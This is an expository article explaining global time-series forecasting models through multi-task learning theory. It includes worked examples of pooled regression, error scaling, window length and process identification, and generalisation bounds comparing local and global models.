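# Global forecasting models as multi-task learning: why one model trained on many time series can beat separate models, and when it cannot

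## What is a global forecasting model, and in what sense does it learn many tasks?

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as the monthly sales of one product. Forecasters have traditionally fitted a separate statistical model to each series. With a global forecasting model, they instead fit a single function to all the series together and use it to forecast each one. Machine learning researchers have studied a closely related practice since the 1990s, called multi-task learning, in which one learner trains on several prediction problems at once. Their theory helps explain why one function for thousands of different series often forecasts them better than thousands of functions fitted one by one.

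A retailer with 1,000 products and five years of monthly sales for each has 1,000 time series of 60 observations. If it wants to forecast the next three months, the forecast horizon is three. A forecasting function takes the most recent observations of a series and returns a forecast. The number of observations it takes is its window, or memory. With a window of twelve, the function uses the last year of sales to forecast the next month. To forecast the second and third months, the retailer can append each forecast to the series and apply the function again.

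A local model is fitted to only one series, so this retailer needs 1,000 of them. They may all have the same form, such as a weighted sum of the last twelve monthly values, but each has its own weights. A global model is one forecasting function, with one set of parameters, fitted to all the series and applied to each separately. In the notation of Zanotti (2025), *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, a local method estimates parameters θᵢ for each series i, and a global method estimates a single Θ. The choice between them can involve many thousands of series. The data in that study include 30,490 daily series of unit sales at Walmart, from the M5 forecasting competition, and weekly sales of 15,053 products from online vendors, from the VN1 competition.

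### Pooling two series by hand

The simplest global model is an ordinary linear regression, which Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021) use as their baseline in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*. They cut every series into windows, stack the resulting tables and run least squares on the combined table. For example, suppose that over four months a shop sells 10, 16, 12 and 14 umbrellas, and 500, 300, 400 and 400 pencils.

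With a window of two, each product yields two rows, each pairing two consecutive months with the month that follows. Before stacking the rows, we divide each series by its average month-to-month change. Umbrella sales changed by 6, 4 and 2, an average of 4. Pencil sales changed by 200, 100 and 0, an average of 100.

| Series | Window (units sold) | Target | Rescaled window | Rescaled target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
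| Umbrellas | 10, 16 | 12 | 2.5, 4 | 3 |
| Umbrellas | 16, 12 | 14 | 4, 3 | 3.5 |
| Pencils | 500, 300 | 400 | 5, 3 | 4 |
| Pencils | 300, 400 | 400 | 3, 4 | 4 |

The regression needs two weights, one for the older month and one for the newer. Least squares on the four rescaled rows gives about 0.49 and 0.53. The last two months of umbrella sales, rescaled, are 3 and 3.5, so the forecast is 3.33, or 13.3 umbrellas after we multiply by 4 to undo the rescaling. For pencils, the same weights give 4.08, or 408 pencils. The regression receives only the windows and targets, not the first column of the table, which names the product.

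Separate regressions give weights of 0.59 and 0.38 for umbrellas, and 0.36 and 0.73 for pencils. Each of these local models reproduces its own two targets exactly, while the pooled weights miss the four targets by 0.21 on average in rescaled units. But the exact fit means very little, because two free weights can match almost any two rows, even pure noise. This is a small example of overfitting, where a model with too much freedom for the amount of data fits the noise in the sample along with the pattern.

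The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the data used to fit it. The two local regressions fit their data exactly, so any error they make in the fifth month is part of the gap. How large the gap can become depends partly on the hypothesis class, the set of functions a learning method can choose from. Here, that set contains one function for every possible pair of weights. The local approach chooses a function for each product, while the pooled approach chooses one for all of them. Montero-Manso and Hyndman point out that a small gap does not guarantee a good forecast. For example, a function that always returned zero would do about equally badly on old and new data.

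For the retailer with 1,000 products, a window of twelve gives each product 48 rows from which to estimate twelve weights. The stacked table has 48,000 rows for the same twelve weights, enough data to fit a far more flexible function. Montero-Manso and Hyndman fit polynomials, boosted regression trees and a five-layer neural network to this kind of table.

### Scale, and how to average errors across series

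Without the rescaling, least squares gives weights of 0.36 and 0.73, which match the weights for pencils alone to two decimals, because squared errors on a series in the hundreds are much larger than those on a series in the tens. Series in real collections can differ in scale much more than these do. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), in *DeepAR*, an early neural global model from Amazon, plotted the sales rates of Amazon's products and found roughly a power law over several orders of magnitude, with a great many products that hardly sell and a few that sell in very large numbers. Their network divides the inputs from each series by one plus that series' average value, then restores the scale at the output.

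The divisor in the umbrella example comes from an error measure that most of the later comparisons rely on. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, after showing that the usual percentage errors become infinite or undefined on ordinary data, for instance when a product sells nothing in some month. For a series y₁, …, y_T,

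MASE = (average absolute forecast error) ÷ (average of |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| over the fitting period).

The denominator of MASE is the average error of a naive forecast that repeats the last value. A MASE of 2 means that the forecasts' average error is about twice that of the naive one-step forecast on the historical data. The units cancel, so one can average MASE across series as different as umbrella sales, pencil sales and unemployment rates. Montero-Manso and Hyndman divide each series by this denominator before fitting, so minimising the absolute error amounts to minimising MASE.

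Rescaling can discard useful information about the level of a series. One of their datasets records the share of time that a traffic lane is occupied, which cannot exceed 1. A series close to that ceiling has little room to rise, but after rescaling it may look just like a series in the middle of the range. They tested the effect of rescaling on a neural network with a window of twelve. Averaged over datasets, rescaling lowered MASE by about 5% but raised the plain absolute error by 2%. When they also gave the network each series' scale as an extra input, the plain absolute error was 0.4% lower than without rescaling. These effects are small, and because MASE ignores scale, it is bound to favor a method that discards scale.

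### From series to tasks

Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, described multi-task learning as a way to improve generalisation on one task by using the information in the training signals of related tasks. The model learns the tasks in parallel with a shared representation, meaning a part of the model that turns raw input into features for all of them. Later authors usually start from this description.

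The standard network has a simple shape. The inputs feed a hidden layer that all tasks share, and from that layer a separate output, now often called a head, leads to each task. In symbols, the prediction for task k is

fₖ(x) = wₖ · h(x),

where h(x) stands for the shared features and wₖ for the weights of that task's own head. Training adds up the errors at all the heads, so every task pulls on h. The single-task alternative is a set of unconnected networks, each with its own h.

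One of Caruana's experiments used simulated images of a road. The multi-task network's main task was to predict the steering direction, and eight extra outputs predicted things such as the number of lanes and the position of the road's edges. Its steering error was 16% lower than that of the best single-task network and 28% lower than the single-task average, although all the networks trained on the same images. When Caruana randomly shuffled the extra tasks' targets among the images, the advantage disappeared. So the gain came from the content of the extra targets, not just from having more outputs.

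To carry this over to forecasting, let each task be the problem of forecasting one particular series, and let x be a window from that series. A direct transcription of Caruana's network would compute shared features from every window and keep one head per product. A purely global model goes further and shares the head as well:

f(x) = w · h(x).

The model has no subscript for the series, and its input contains no series label, so if umbrellas and pencils produced identical rescaled windows, they would receive identical rescaled forecasts. For this reason, Montero-Manso and Hyndman treat global models as a special class within multi-task learning. Many working systems are not purely global, because they keep some parameters for each series. A purely global model has no parameters that belong to one series, so a forecaster can apply it to a series outside the original collection, which is the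 purpose of pretrained forecasting models.

Pooled forecasting differs from Caruana's road-image experiment in a way that affects which theory applies. Each road image came with nine targets, one per task, so the extra tasks added labels to the same examples. A window of umbrella sales has one target, the next month's sales, so adding pencils adds new examples. Jonathan Baxter's mathematical theory, then the most developed for such networks, assumed separate training examples for each task. Caruana remarked that it therefore did not quite fit his own experiments. Pooled forecasting comes closer to meeting Baxter's assumption.

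Caruana also applied multi-task learning to a kind of time series, with different horizons as the tasks. A network predicted a robot's sonar and camera readings 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres ahead. Joint training cut the error by about 10% at 4 metres and 11% at 8, and raised it by 3% at 1 metre, though that increase was not statistically significant. This is multi-task learning without pooling a collection of series, because all the tasks use the same stream of readings. From here on, a task is always a series.

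### Shared parameters are not shared inputs

Global and multivariate models both take in a group of series, but a multivariate model uses the past of one series to help forecast another. In the shop, it would use pencil and umbrella sales from the same months to predict next month's umbrella sales. This adds columns to the regression table, whereas pooling adds rows. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019) make the same distinction in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*. They explain that estimating parameters across all series does not imply that the forecasts depend on one another, and that a global model usually forecasts each series on its own.

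A multivariate model needs current values of all its input series when it forecasts, while a global model needs only the series being forecast. Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of an epidemic. A global model could draw on outbreaks from different decades, or even of different pathogens, in the hope that they rise and fall in similar ways, while a multivariate model has to use the present outbreak and whatever influences it now. A model can also be both global and multivariate. For example, someone with data on income and electricity use for thousands of households could fit one model that uses both variables to forecast each household and shares its parameters across all of them.

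Their theoretical case for pooling assumes that the series are independent. When the series depend strongly on each other, the guarantees weaken, and a multivariate method may work better.

### Analogous series, then neural networks

Pooling is much older than its present name. Montero-Manso and Hyndman trace the literature on forecasting groups of series back to at least 1962. Duncan, Gorr and Szczypula (1993), in *Bayesian Forecasting for Seemingly Unrelated Time-Series*, studied local government revenues, which come as many short, irregular series. One town's revenue does not cause another's, but business cycles affect them all. Forecasters in this tradition called such series analogous. They usually pooled partially, compromising between an estimate for the group and one for the single series, and they kept the pooled models about as simple as the local ones.

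Hewamalage and colleagues report that Slawek Smyl won a 2016 forecasting competition with two global recurrent neural networks, one for each of the two forecast horizons. A year later, Salinas and colleagues introduced DeepAR, a recurrent network that trains on windows from every series in the dataset. They gave another reason for pooling besides short records, which is that data from related series make it possible to fit more complex models without overfitting.

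Researchers in both periods relied on the word "related" without defining it precisely. Montero-Manso and Hyndman observe that forecasters had introduced the notion through examples and had never formally defined it. In 1997, Caruana listed the lack of a good definition of related tasks among the most important open problems in multi-task learning. A more recent article, *Forecasting Related Time Series*, defines series as related if they follow similar stochastic processes, depend on each other statistically, or both. Only similarity seems to matter for a purely global model, since it affects whether one set of weights can serve several series, whereas dependence affects whether the past of one series helps to predict another.

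By 2021, global methods had done well even on collections of series that hardly anyone would call related. The earlier belief that the series had to be similar was reasonable, since a single function that forecasts every series might be expected to work only if they all follow roughly the same law. Montero-Manso and Hyndman set out to explain how global methods could succeed without that similarity.

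## How can one function forecast series that behave differently?

A forecasting function takes the history of a series as its input, so it can forecast two series differently whenever their histories differ. Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved that if the function receives each full history, local and global methods can produce the same forecasts, even when the series do not resemble each other. Their proof covers which forecasts a method can produce, not how well it learns from limited data.

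### A proof by lookup table

The result concerns learning algorithms, which take data and return a forecasting function. Suppose that a collection holds K series, X₁ to X_K. A local algorithm A takes one series Xᵢ and returns a function fᵢ, so its forecast for that series is fᵢ(Xᵢ). A global algorithm takes the whole collection and returns one function g, and its forecasts are g(X₁) to g(X_K). Proposition 1 in their paper has two parts:

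1. For any global algorithm, there is a local algorithm that gives the same forecast for every series in the collection.
2. For any local algorithm, there is a global algorithm that gives the same forecast for every series in the collection.

The first part is easy. A local algorithm can ignore its data and return g every time.

For the second part, we start with the K forecasts that the local algorithm produces. We need one function g with g(Xᵢ) = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for every series. If all K histories are different, a lookup table that matches each history to its forecast works. So does a polynomial through the same points.

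A single function could fail to reproduce the local forecasts only if two identical histories had different forecasts, because a function cannot return two values for one input. But a local algorithm is itself a function of the history, so when Xᵢ = Xⱼ, it returns fᵢ = fⱼ. A single function can therefore reproduce all the local forecasts, which completes the proof.

We can also write g explicitly:

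g(X) = [A(X)](X).

This means fitting the local model to X and then applying the fitted model to X. The formula is the same for every series, so it defines a single function, even though computing it involves fitting a model. In a sense this is still local forecasting, which is why the proposition needs no assumption about similarity between the series.

A neural network can carry out a computation of this kind with fixed weights. *Transformers and Their Roles as Time Series Foundation Models* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves this for autoregressive series, in which each value is a sum of the previous few values, each multiplied by a coefficient, plus noise. A single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can take any such series with up to a chosen number of lags, estimate its coefficients by least squares, and forecast with them. Each layer in the main part of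 the construction performs one step of gradient descent, so the distance from the exact least-squares forecast shrinks exponentially as layers are added. The proof assumes that the least-squares problem is well-conditioned and has a bounded solution.

### Why the argument fails for regression in general

Montero-Manso and Hyndman give the example of predicting ice cream sales and umbrella sales from the temperature. On a day of 30 degrees, a shop might sell 200 ice creams and two umbrellas. Two separate regressions can learn how each product's sales depend on temperature, but a single function of temperature fitted to both series has to return the same prediction for both, because its input is 30 in each case.

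The proof fails for ordinary regression at the step about identical inputs. Two regression tasks can pair the same input with different targets, and a local learner can fit each pairing because it has the targets for that task. In forecasting, no learner has the future values, so a local algorithm has no basis for forecasting two identical histories differently. Adding each product's own past sales to the temperature restores the equivalence, because the sales histories differ. Caruana's networks instead avoided the problem by giving each task its own output.

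The proposition also assumes that the local algorithm uses only the series. A shopkeeper who knows that the supplier is about to discontinue one product can forecast zero sales for it, but a function of past sales would give the same forecast to a continuing product with the same history. Montero-Manso and Hyndman acknowledge that forecasters can usually express such prior information only through local models.

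The proposition shows that one function is not inherently too restrictive for dissimilar series, but it proves only that g exists and doesn't guarantee that training will find a good one. Building the lookup table requires the local forecasts, and if those are bad, g is equally bad. The function may also have to be very irregular. Two products might have histories that differ by one unit in one month several years ago, yet receive very different local forecasts, so g would have to jump between them. A method that fits fairly smooth functions to limited data is unlikely to find such a function.

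### What a short window hides

The equivalence no longer holds when a forecasting function receives only a window of recent values, as most do. Two series can match within the window but differ before it. A local method fits a separate function to each whole series, so it may forecast the two differently. A global function receives the same input for both and returns the same forecast.

For example, suppose that sales of one product alternate and sales of another grow steadily:

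- Product A: 10, 12, 10, 12, 10, 12
- Product B: 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12

With a window of two, the input for both products is 10 and 12. A local model for A can learn to repeat the value from two months ago, which gives 10. A local model for B can learn to repeat the last change, which gives 14. Both forecasts are right if the patterns continue. A global function must return the same forecast for both products because their inputs are identical. The forecast that minimizes squared error across the two is 12, which is wrong by 2 for each.

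With a window of three, the inputs become 12, 10, 12 and 8, 10, 12, so a single function can give each a different forecast. A linear rule that adds the last two values and subtracts the one before them is enough. It gives 12 + 10 − 12 = 10 for A and 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 for B, and it stays correct for both products in later months. Montero-Manso and Hyndman conclude that a global model is guaranteed to match the local models it replaces only if it has a longer memory than they do.

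Series with similar-looking histories but different futures are easy to find in real collections. *Aurora* (2025), which presents a pretrained forecasting model, shows several such pairs from public benchmarks. One pair is a monthly tourism series and a monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition. Another is two series from the same bitcoin dataset.

Researchers who work with sensor networks, such as traffic detectors, call this spatial indistinguishability. In *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2023) classified datasets by how common it is and found that modeling the links between sensors helps only where it is common. *Addressing Spatial Indistinguishability in Spatiotemporal Prediction via Optimal Transport-Guided Masking* (2026) still describes it as a critical challenge, and proposes predicting the future readings of such sensors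 from what other sensors record at the same time.

However, a longer window will not always help with these pairs, because two runs of the same noisy process can look alike for a while and then diverge. Divergence is therefore weak evidence that two series come from different processes.

### Two kinds of series and one shared rule

Noise also makes it harder for a single rule to serve different processes, as a small artificial collection shows. Half of its series follow the first equation below, and the other half follow the second:

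x(t) = 0.9 x(t−1) + e(t)

x(t) = −0.9 x(t−1) + e(t)

The noise e(t) is independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and variance s². Series of the first kind drift, so a high value usually follows a high value. Series of the second kind zigzag around zero. With enough data, a local model with a window of one learns the right coefficient for its series, and its expected squared error is s², the lowest possible. More generally, for a single autoregressive process with p lags, a linear rule on the last p observations can reach the noise variance. *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule as its benchmark.

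Suppose we fit one linear rule, b·x(t−1), to the whole collection. Least squares sets b to the average covariance between consecutive observations divided by the average variance. Every series has variance s²/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26 s². The covariance is 0.9 times the variance for half the series and −0.9 times the variance for the rest, so the average covariance is zero and b = 0. The shared rule therefore always forecasts zero, and its mean squared error equals the variance, 5.26 s².

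A second lag helps. If we substitute each equation into itself, we get

x(t) = 0.81 x(t−2) ± 0.9 e(t−1) + e(t).

The coefficient on x(t−2) is 0.81 for both kinds of series, because squaring removes the sign. A shared rule can therefore skip the latest observation and forecast 0.81 x(t−2). This forecast omits the noise that entered one step ago, which adds 0.81 s² to the error and brings it to 1.81 s².

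Further lags do not improve a linear rule, because least squares depends on the data only through average covariances. In this collection, the information that separates the two kinds of series cancels out in those averages, which are the same as for a single process with coefficient 0.81 at lag two and noise variance 1.81 s².

A nonlinear rule can do better with the same two observations. If they have the same sign, it forecasts 0.9 times the last one, and if they have opposite signs, it forecasts −0.9 times the last one. This picks the wrong kind of series about 14% of the time, but mostly when the last value is small and the mistake costs little. The expected error is 1.32 s². With a longer window, the rule can add up the products of neighbouring observations,

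S = Σ x(i) x(i−1),

and use the sign of S, which is also the sign of the estimated lag-one correlation. As the window grows, S almost always has the right sign and the error approaches s².

Each series in this collection obeys a linear equation, but the best shared rule is nonlinear, because it multiplies the last observation by a quantity computed from the window. Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, found the same limitation of linear rules in simulations with many different two-lag autoregressive processes. Local linear models came close to the minimum error with a window of two, but a global linear model did not, even with a window of 300. Local models still came close when each was trained on only 300 observations, so the 300 values in the global model's window contained enough information about each process, but a linear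 function could not use it.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer cannot beat a linear rule on data from a single autoregressive process with fixed coefficients. This does not rule out a benefit on a mixed collection, where the model must also work out which process produced each series. The features in their network are products of three past values, and S·x(t−1), the term needed to forecast our mixed collection, is a sum of such products. These features may therefore be valuable on a mixture even though they bring no benefit on a single process.

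Networks can learn such rules in training. Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, trained transformers on noise-free sequences in which each vector is the previous one multiplied by a matrix W, with a new W for every sequence. In one dimension, the matrices they chose would reduce to 1 and −1, which is similar to our example but without noise. The trained network first estimates W from the sequence and then applies the estimate. They also explain that a linear recurrent network fails at this task because its fixed weights would have to change with W. Their proofs cover simplified one-layer networks and matrices that commute, and their experiments extend to matrices that do not.

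### Averaging over the possible processes

Butera and colleagues give a general account of what a global model has to do. They assume that each series comes from a process with its own parameters φ, which nature draws from a distribution common to the whole collection. In the example above, φ is either 0.9 or −0.9. For a window w, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is

E[x(t) | w] = ∫ E[x(t) | w, φ] · p(φ | w) dφ.

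The first factor is the forecast we would make if we knew the process. The second is the posterior probability of that process, which is its probability given the observed window. The best forecast is thus the average of the forecasts for all the processes that could have produced the window, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Butera and colleagues call inferring these probabilities generative process identification, or process identification for short.

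For the mixed collection, we can work out the formula exactly. The two kinds of series are equally common, so

p(φ = 0.9 | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.8 S/s²)),

and the best forecast is

0.9 · tanh(0.9 S/s²) · x(t−1).

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and equals zero when S is zero. If S is large and positive, the forecast is close to 0.9 x(t−1), as it would be for a drifting series. If S is close to zero, the window gives little evidence about the kind of series, and the forecast is also close to zero. Shrinking the forecast when the evidence is weak lowers the error for a window of two from 1.32 s² to about 1.23 s².

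| Forecasting rule | Observations used | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each series | 1 | s² |
| Best shared rule of any form | 1 | 5.26 s² |
| Best shared linear rule | 2 or more | 1.81 s² |
| Sign of the product of the last two values | 2 | 1.32 s² |
| Posterior average | 2 | 1.23 s² |
| Posterior average | many | approaches s² |

A network can learn this average from data. Butera and colleagues trained a network with only four hidden units on data from two autoregressive processes with two lags each. With a window of two, its predictions closely matched the average calculated from the formula. Both the predictions and the average were less accurate than forecasts made with knowledge of the true process.

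*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training leads toward this average. When a network trains on sequences from many sources to predict probabilities for the next item, its expected loss is lowest if it averages the predictions for each source, weighted by that source's probability given the sequence so far. One of the paper's examples is a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. After h heads in n flips, the best predicted probability of another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which starts at one half and moves toward the observed frequency.

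This argument holds only if the network is flexible enough to represent the mixture and training converges to it. Genewein and colleagues add that limited data and unfamiliar inputs can also prevent real models from reaching the ideal.

The posterior average differs from the in-network least squares that Wu and colleagues constructed because it also uses information from the collection about which processes are plausible. In the mixed collection, least squares must estimate a coefficient that could be any number, while the posterior average only weighs 0.9 against −0.9. This advantage comes from pooling, and it is considerable when the window is short.

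Wu and colleagues may have observed something similar when they trained a 12-layer transformer on artificial autoregressive series. As the input grew longer, the transformer's error fell toward the noise variance about as fast as the error of least squares did. In a test with ten input variables, more than in any training series, the transformer needed fewer observations than least squares to reach the same accuracy.

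### Why the window must exceed the memory of the process

Butera and colleagues then prove that process identification usually requires additional observations. They consider stationary processes with a memory of P, in which the next value depends on the last P values and on nothing earlier:

x(t) = g(last P values; φ) + ε(t).

The noise ε(t) is independent, with mean zero and constant variance. Anyone who knew φ would need only P observations to reach the minimum error, Var(ε). Their theorem states that a global model needs a window longer than P to reach it, under the assumption that

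E[ Var( E[x(t) | last P values, φ] | last P values ) ] > 0.

The assumption is that the last P observations leave several processes plausible, and that these processes imply different forecasts. It fails if P observations always identify the process, or if all the plausible processes imply the same forecast. Butera and colleagues consider the assumption very reasonable for noisy, related series, and it is hard to think of a realistic collection that would violate it.

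The proof splits the error into two terms. For a window of W observations, where W is at least P, the best possible global forecast has an expected squared error of

E[ Var( E[x(t) | last P values, φ] | last W values ) ] + Var(ε).

The second term is noise, which no window can reduce. The first measures how much the forecasts of the plausible processes differ, with each process weighted by its posterior probability. When W = P, this term is positive by assumption, so the model cannot reach the minimum. A window shorter than P may also omit observations that the process depends on.

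In the mixed collection, P is one. After a single observation x, the forecast is 0.9x for one kind of series and −0.9x for the other, and both kinds are equally probable. The variance between these forecasts is 0.81x², which averages 4.26 s². Adding the noise variance, s², gives 5.26 s², which is the error of the linear rule with one lag. No function of one observation, however complex, can have a lower error. A second observation reduces the average variance between the forecasts to about 0.23 s².

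The theorem gives a necessary condition but does not establish what window length is sufficient. That depends on how quickly additional observations distinguish the candidate processes and how much distinguishing them improves the forecasts. Coefficients of 0.5 and 0.6 are much harder to tell apart than 0.9 and −0.9. But a shared linear rule that never distinguishes 0.5 from 0.6 has an expected error only about 0.4% above s², because the two processes imply almost the same forecasts.

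### One thousand simulated series

To measure the effect, Butera and colleagues simulated 1,000 series with a memory of two. Each follows

x(t) = tanh(φ₁ x(t−1) + φ₂ x(t−2)) + ε(t),

with its own pair of coefficients, drawn at random between about −0.71 and 0.71. They trained small recurrent networks, which process a window one observation at a time, either separately on each series or jointly on all of them.

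The local networks came close to the minimum error with a window of two. The global network needed much longer windows to get close, both on later values of the training series and on series it had never seen. Changing the size of the network made no significant difference. The global network behaved similarly on processes with memories of four and six, but the relative gap to the minimum error was larger.

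They then gave a version of the global network 46 consecutive older observations from the same series as an extra input. In testing, these observations ended 50 steps before the recent window began. With this input, the network came close to the minimum error using a recent window of only two values. In these simulations, once the process is known, only the last two values help predict the next one. The older observations could therefore help only by helping the network identify the process, which is strong evidence for their explanation.

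The simulation measures the drawback of pooling but not its main benefit, which is reduced overfitting. Each series had 10,000 observations, most of them available for training, so the local networks were unlikely to overfit. They would be much more likely to overfit on a retailer's data with only 60 monthly observations per product.

### Older observations in pretrained models

Butera and colleagues ran a similar test on Moirai2 and TimerXL, two large forecasting models already trained on series from many domains. The models used hourly measurements of traffic in San Diego, electricity use by Irish businesses, and temperature and solar radiation across the United States to forecast the next 24 hours.

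The models received either an ordinary window of increasing length or the most recent 24 hours joined to an older stretch of increasing length, which ended two weeks before those 24 hours began. On most of the datasets, the error followed a similar trend in both cases. The two-week gap should have removed much of the benefit of long windows if they helped mainly because distant values affect the next ones directly. The models had never trained on spliced inputs, and some of the forecasts made from those inputs appeared shifted up or down.

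This result is harder to interpret than the simulation. Two weeks is a whole number of daily and weekly cycles, so traffic in the older stretch rises and falls at the right hours and on the right days. A model could use this pattern to identify the kind of road, or it could copy the pattern from the same hour in earlier weeks, which is closer to direct dependence on the past. Nobody knows the true memory of the process behind real data, so the experiment cannot fully separate these two explanations. Either could also explain the accuracy gains from longer windows that Montero-Manso and Hyndman found on most of their benchmark datasets.

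## Why does sharing one function reduce overfitting?

Fitting a separate function to each series creates many more chances to fit noise than fitting one function to all of them. Montero-Manso and Hyndman express this difference in their Proposition 2 as a pair of upper bounds on the generalisation gap, which they prove using only two standard inequalities.

### From one fixed function to many

Suppose we choose a forecasting function before looking at any data, then record its loss on N observations. We assume that the losses are independent and that each lies between 0 and 1. Their average is the in-sample error, E_in, and the expected value of that average is the out-of-sample error, E_out. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two differ by d or more:

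P(|E_in − E_out| ≥ d) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nd²).

If we accept a probability δ of being wrong, we can set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for d:

d = √[ log(2/δ) / 2N ].

With 50 observations and 95% confidence, d is 0.19.

A learning method, however, looks at the data before it chooses. Someone who tries 1,000 useless functions on 50 observations will probably find one that fits quite well by luck. The union bound allows for this. It states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. So for a hypothesis class H containing |H| functions, the probability that any of them has a misleading in-sample error is at most |H| times the probability for one. Solving for d again gives

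d = √[ (log|H| + log(2/δ)) / 2N ].

With 1,000 candidate functions, d rises from 0.19 to 0.33. The larger value holds whichever function the method picks, even if it tests them all and keeps the best. The Bonferroni correction is a similar adjustment for testing many hypotheses at once.

### From one series to K

With K independent series of N observations each, there are NK losses to average. A global method still picks a single function, from a class J, so its gap is at most

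√[ (log|J| + log(2/δ)) / 2NK ].

The local approach picks a combination of functions, one per series. If it has three candidates for each series, it is choosing among 3ᴷ combinations. If every series has a class of size |H|, there are |H|ᴷ combinations, and the logarithm of that number is K log|H|. The gap is then at most

√[ (K log|H| + log(2/δ)) / 2NK ].

The confidence term, log(2/δ), is small in both cases. If we leave it out, K cancels from the local bound but not from the global one:

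Local: √[ log|H| / 2N ]

Global: √[ log|J| / 2NK ]

Each extra series adds N observations. The local approach must also choose another function for that series, while the global approach uses the added observations to choose the one function shared by all series.

The derivation does not require the series to be similar, because Hoeffding's inequality allows each loss to have its own distribution. In this framework, dissimilar series can still make a global model forecast badly by raising its in-sample error, but they don't widen the bound on the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample error.

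### The numbers for 1,000 products

The retailer has 60 monthly observations for each of its 1,000 products, so N = 50 is a reasonable round figure. Montero-Manso and Hyndman count functions using the fact that computers store numbers with finite precision. A 64-bit parameter has at most 2⁶⁴ possible values, so each parameter adds about 44.4 to the logarithm of the class size. The bounds at 95% confidence are as follows.

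| Approach | Parameters | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 local models | 3 each, 3,000 in total | 1.15 |
| One global model | 25 | 0.11 |
| One global model | 3,000 | 1.15 |

A loss between 0 and 1 can't produce a gap larger than 1, so a bound of 1.15 rules nothing out. Each product would need about 6,000 observations, or 500 years of monthly sales, for the local bound to fall to 0.11.

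The exact figures depend on assuming 64 bits per parameter, which is generous. With 8 bits, the local bound would be 0.41 and the 25-parameter global bound 0.04. But the local and global bounds would still be equal at 3,000 global parameters, because the number of bits per parameter cancels when we compare them.

### A budget for complexity

Montero-Manso and Hyndman treat the break-even point as a limit on the global model's complexity. This limit equals the combined complexity of all the local models, so it grows with the collection, and the global model can be far more complex than any single local model. If the global model stays within the limit and matches the local models' in-sample error, it has the better bound. Earlier researchers who pooled series had instead kept their shared models simple.

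For autoregressive models with one parameter per lag, the budget allows a global window as long as all the local windows combined. A thousand local models with a window of three would allow a global window of 3,000. The retailer's series have only 60 observations, so their length limits the window long before the budget does. A global model may need a longer window than the local models just to match their forecasts.

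A global model may need far fewer parameters than separate local models use in total. The M1 forecasting competition included 617 monthly series, and fitting a separate ARIMA model (a standard local method) to each takes about 1,600 parameters in total. A global linear model with a 25-month window had only 25 parameters and forecast the series more accurately than any of the local benchmarks. Its error fell by almost 30% when the window grew from 12 months to 13, the shortest window that lets a linear rule take the latest value and add the change that occurred at the same time a year earlier. The global model had no prior information about seasonality, whereas the local methods were given the length of the seasonal cycle.

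On other data, the extra complexity was needed. For the monthly series of the later M3 competition, a neural network came close to the local methods, but the global linear model did not at any available window length. Whether a network's bound is low enough to be useful depends on the number of series. With N = 50, a network with 5,000 parameters has a bound of 1.49 on 1,000 series and 0.15 on 100,000, the size of the M4 competition. A window can also be too long. On 767 series of hospital patient counts, the error of the global linear model eventually rose steeply as its window grew, a sign that even the pooled model was overfitting.

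### How far to trust the comparison

Comparing upper bounds is only a heuristic. A method with a worse bound can still have a smaller gap, and at the break-even point in the table both bounds are vacuous. Counting possible parameter values also ignores how a method chooses among them, so it greatly overstates the freedom of a local model whose weights must stay close to sensible values. Montero-Manso and Hyndman acknowledge that their bounds are loose. They compare the heuristic to the complexity penalties statisticians use in model selection, and they recommend choosing models by cross-validation, which tests them on data held back from fitting.

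The budget argument also assumes that the global and local models have equal in-sample error. Some global function can match the local forecasts, but a function class within the budget may not contain it. The M3 linear model was well within the budget but fitted too poorly to compete. A global model with higher in-sample error can still forecast better if the increase is smaller than the reduction in the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample error.

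The guarantee covers the average error over the whole collection. For a single series, Montero-Manso and Hyndman show that the local method has the better bound if both methods use the same hypothesis class. Both use the same N observations of that series, but the local method fits its function to that series alone, while the global method has to fit one function to all the series. A retailer might therefore lower its average error by pooling but get worse forecasts for its most important product.

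Successive observations of a series are rarely independent, so Montero-Manso and Hyndman interpret N as an effective sample size, which grows with the length of the series but is usually smaller. For example, if the correlation between losses is 0.5 one month apart and halves with each further month, the average of 60 losses is about as variable as the average of 20 independent ones. With N = 20, the local bound rises from 1.15 to 1.82 and the 25-parameter global bound from 0.11 to 0.17. The break-even point stays the same because both bounds use the same N.

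This treatment leaves a lot implicit in N, including any change in the process over time. Strictly speaking, the bound applies to an independent copy of the whole collection, as if we could run history again. It applies to the actual future only if the future resembles the past in the relevant respects.

### When all the series share the same shocks

The assumption that the series are independent is harder to defend, because a recession or a heatwave affects the sales of many products in the same month. Sales data for a thousand products observed through one recession contain a thousand records of the same event.

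A simple calculation shows how quickly this matters. Suppose that losses in different months are independent, but that any two products' losses in the same month have a correlation of ρ. The average of all NK losses is then as variable as the average of

NK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent losses. For 1,000 products and N = 50, a correlation of 0.1 reduces 50,000 observations to about 500. Adding products barely helps after that, because the number can never exceed N/ρ, which here is also 500.

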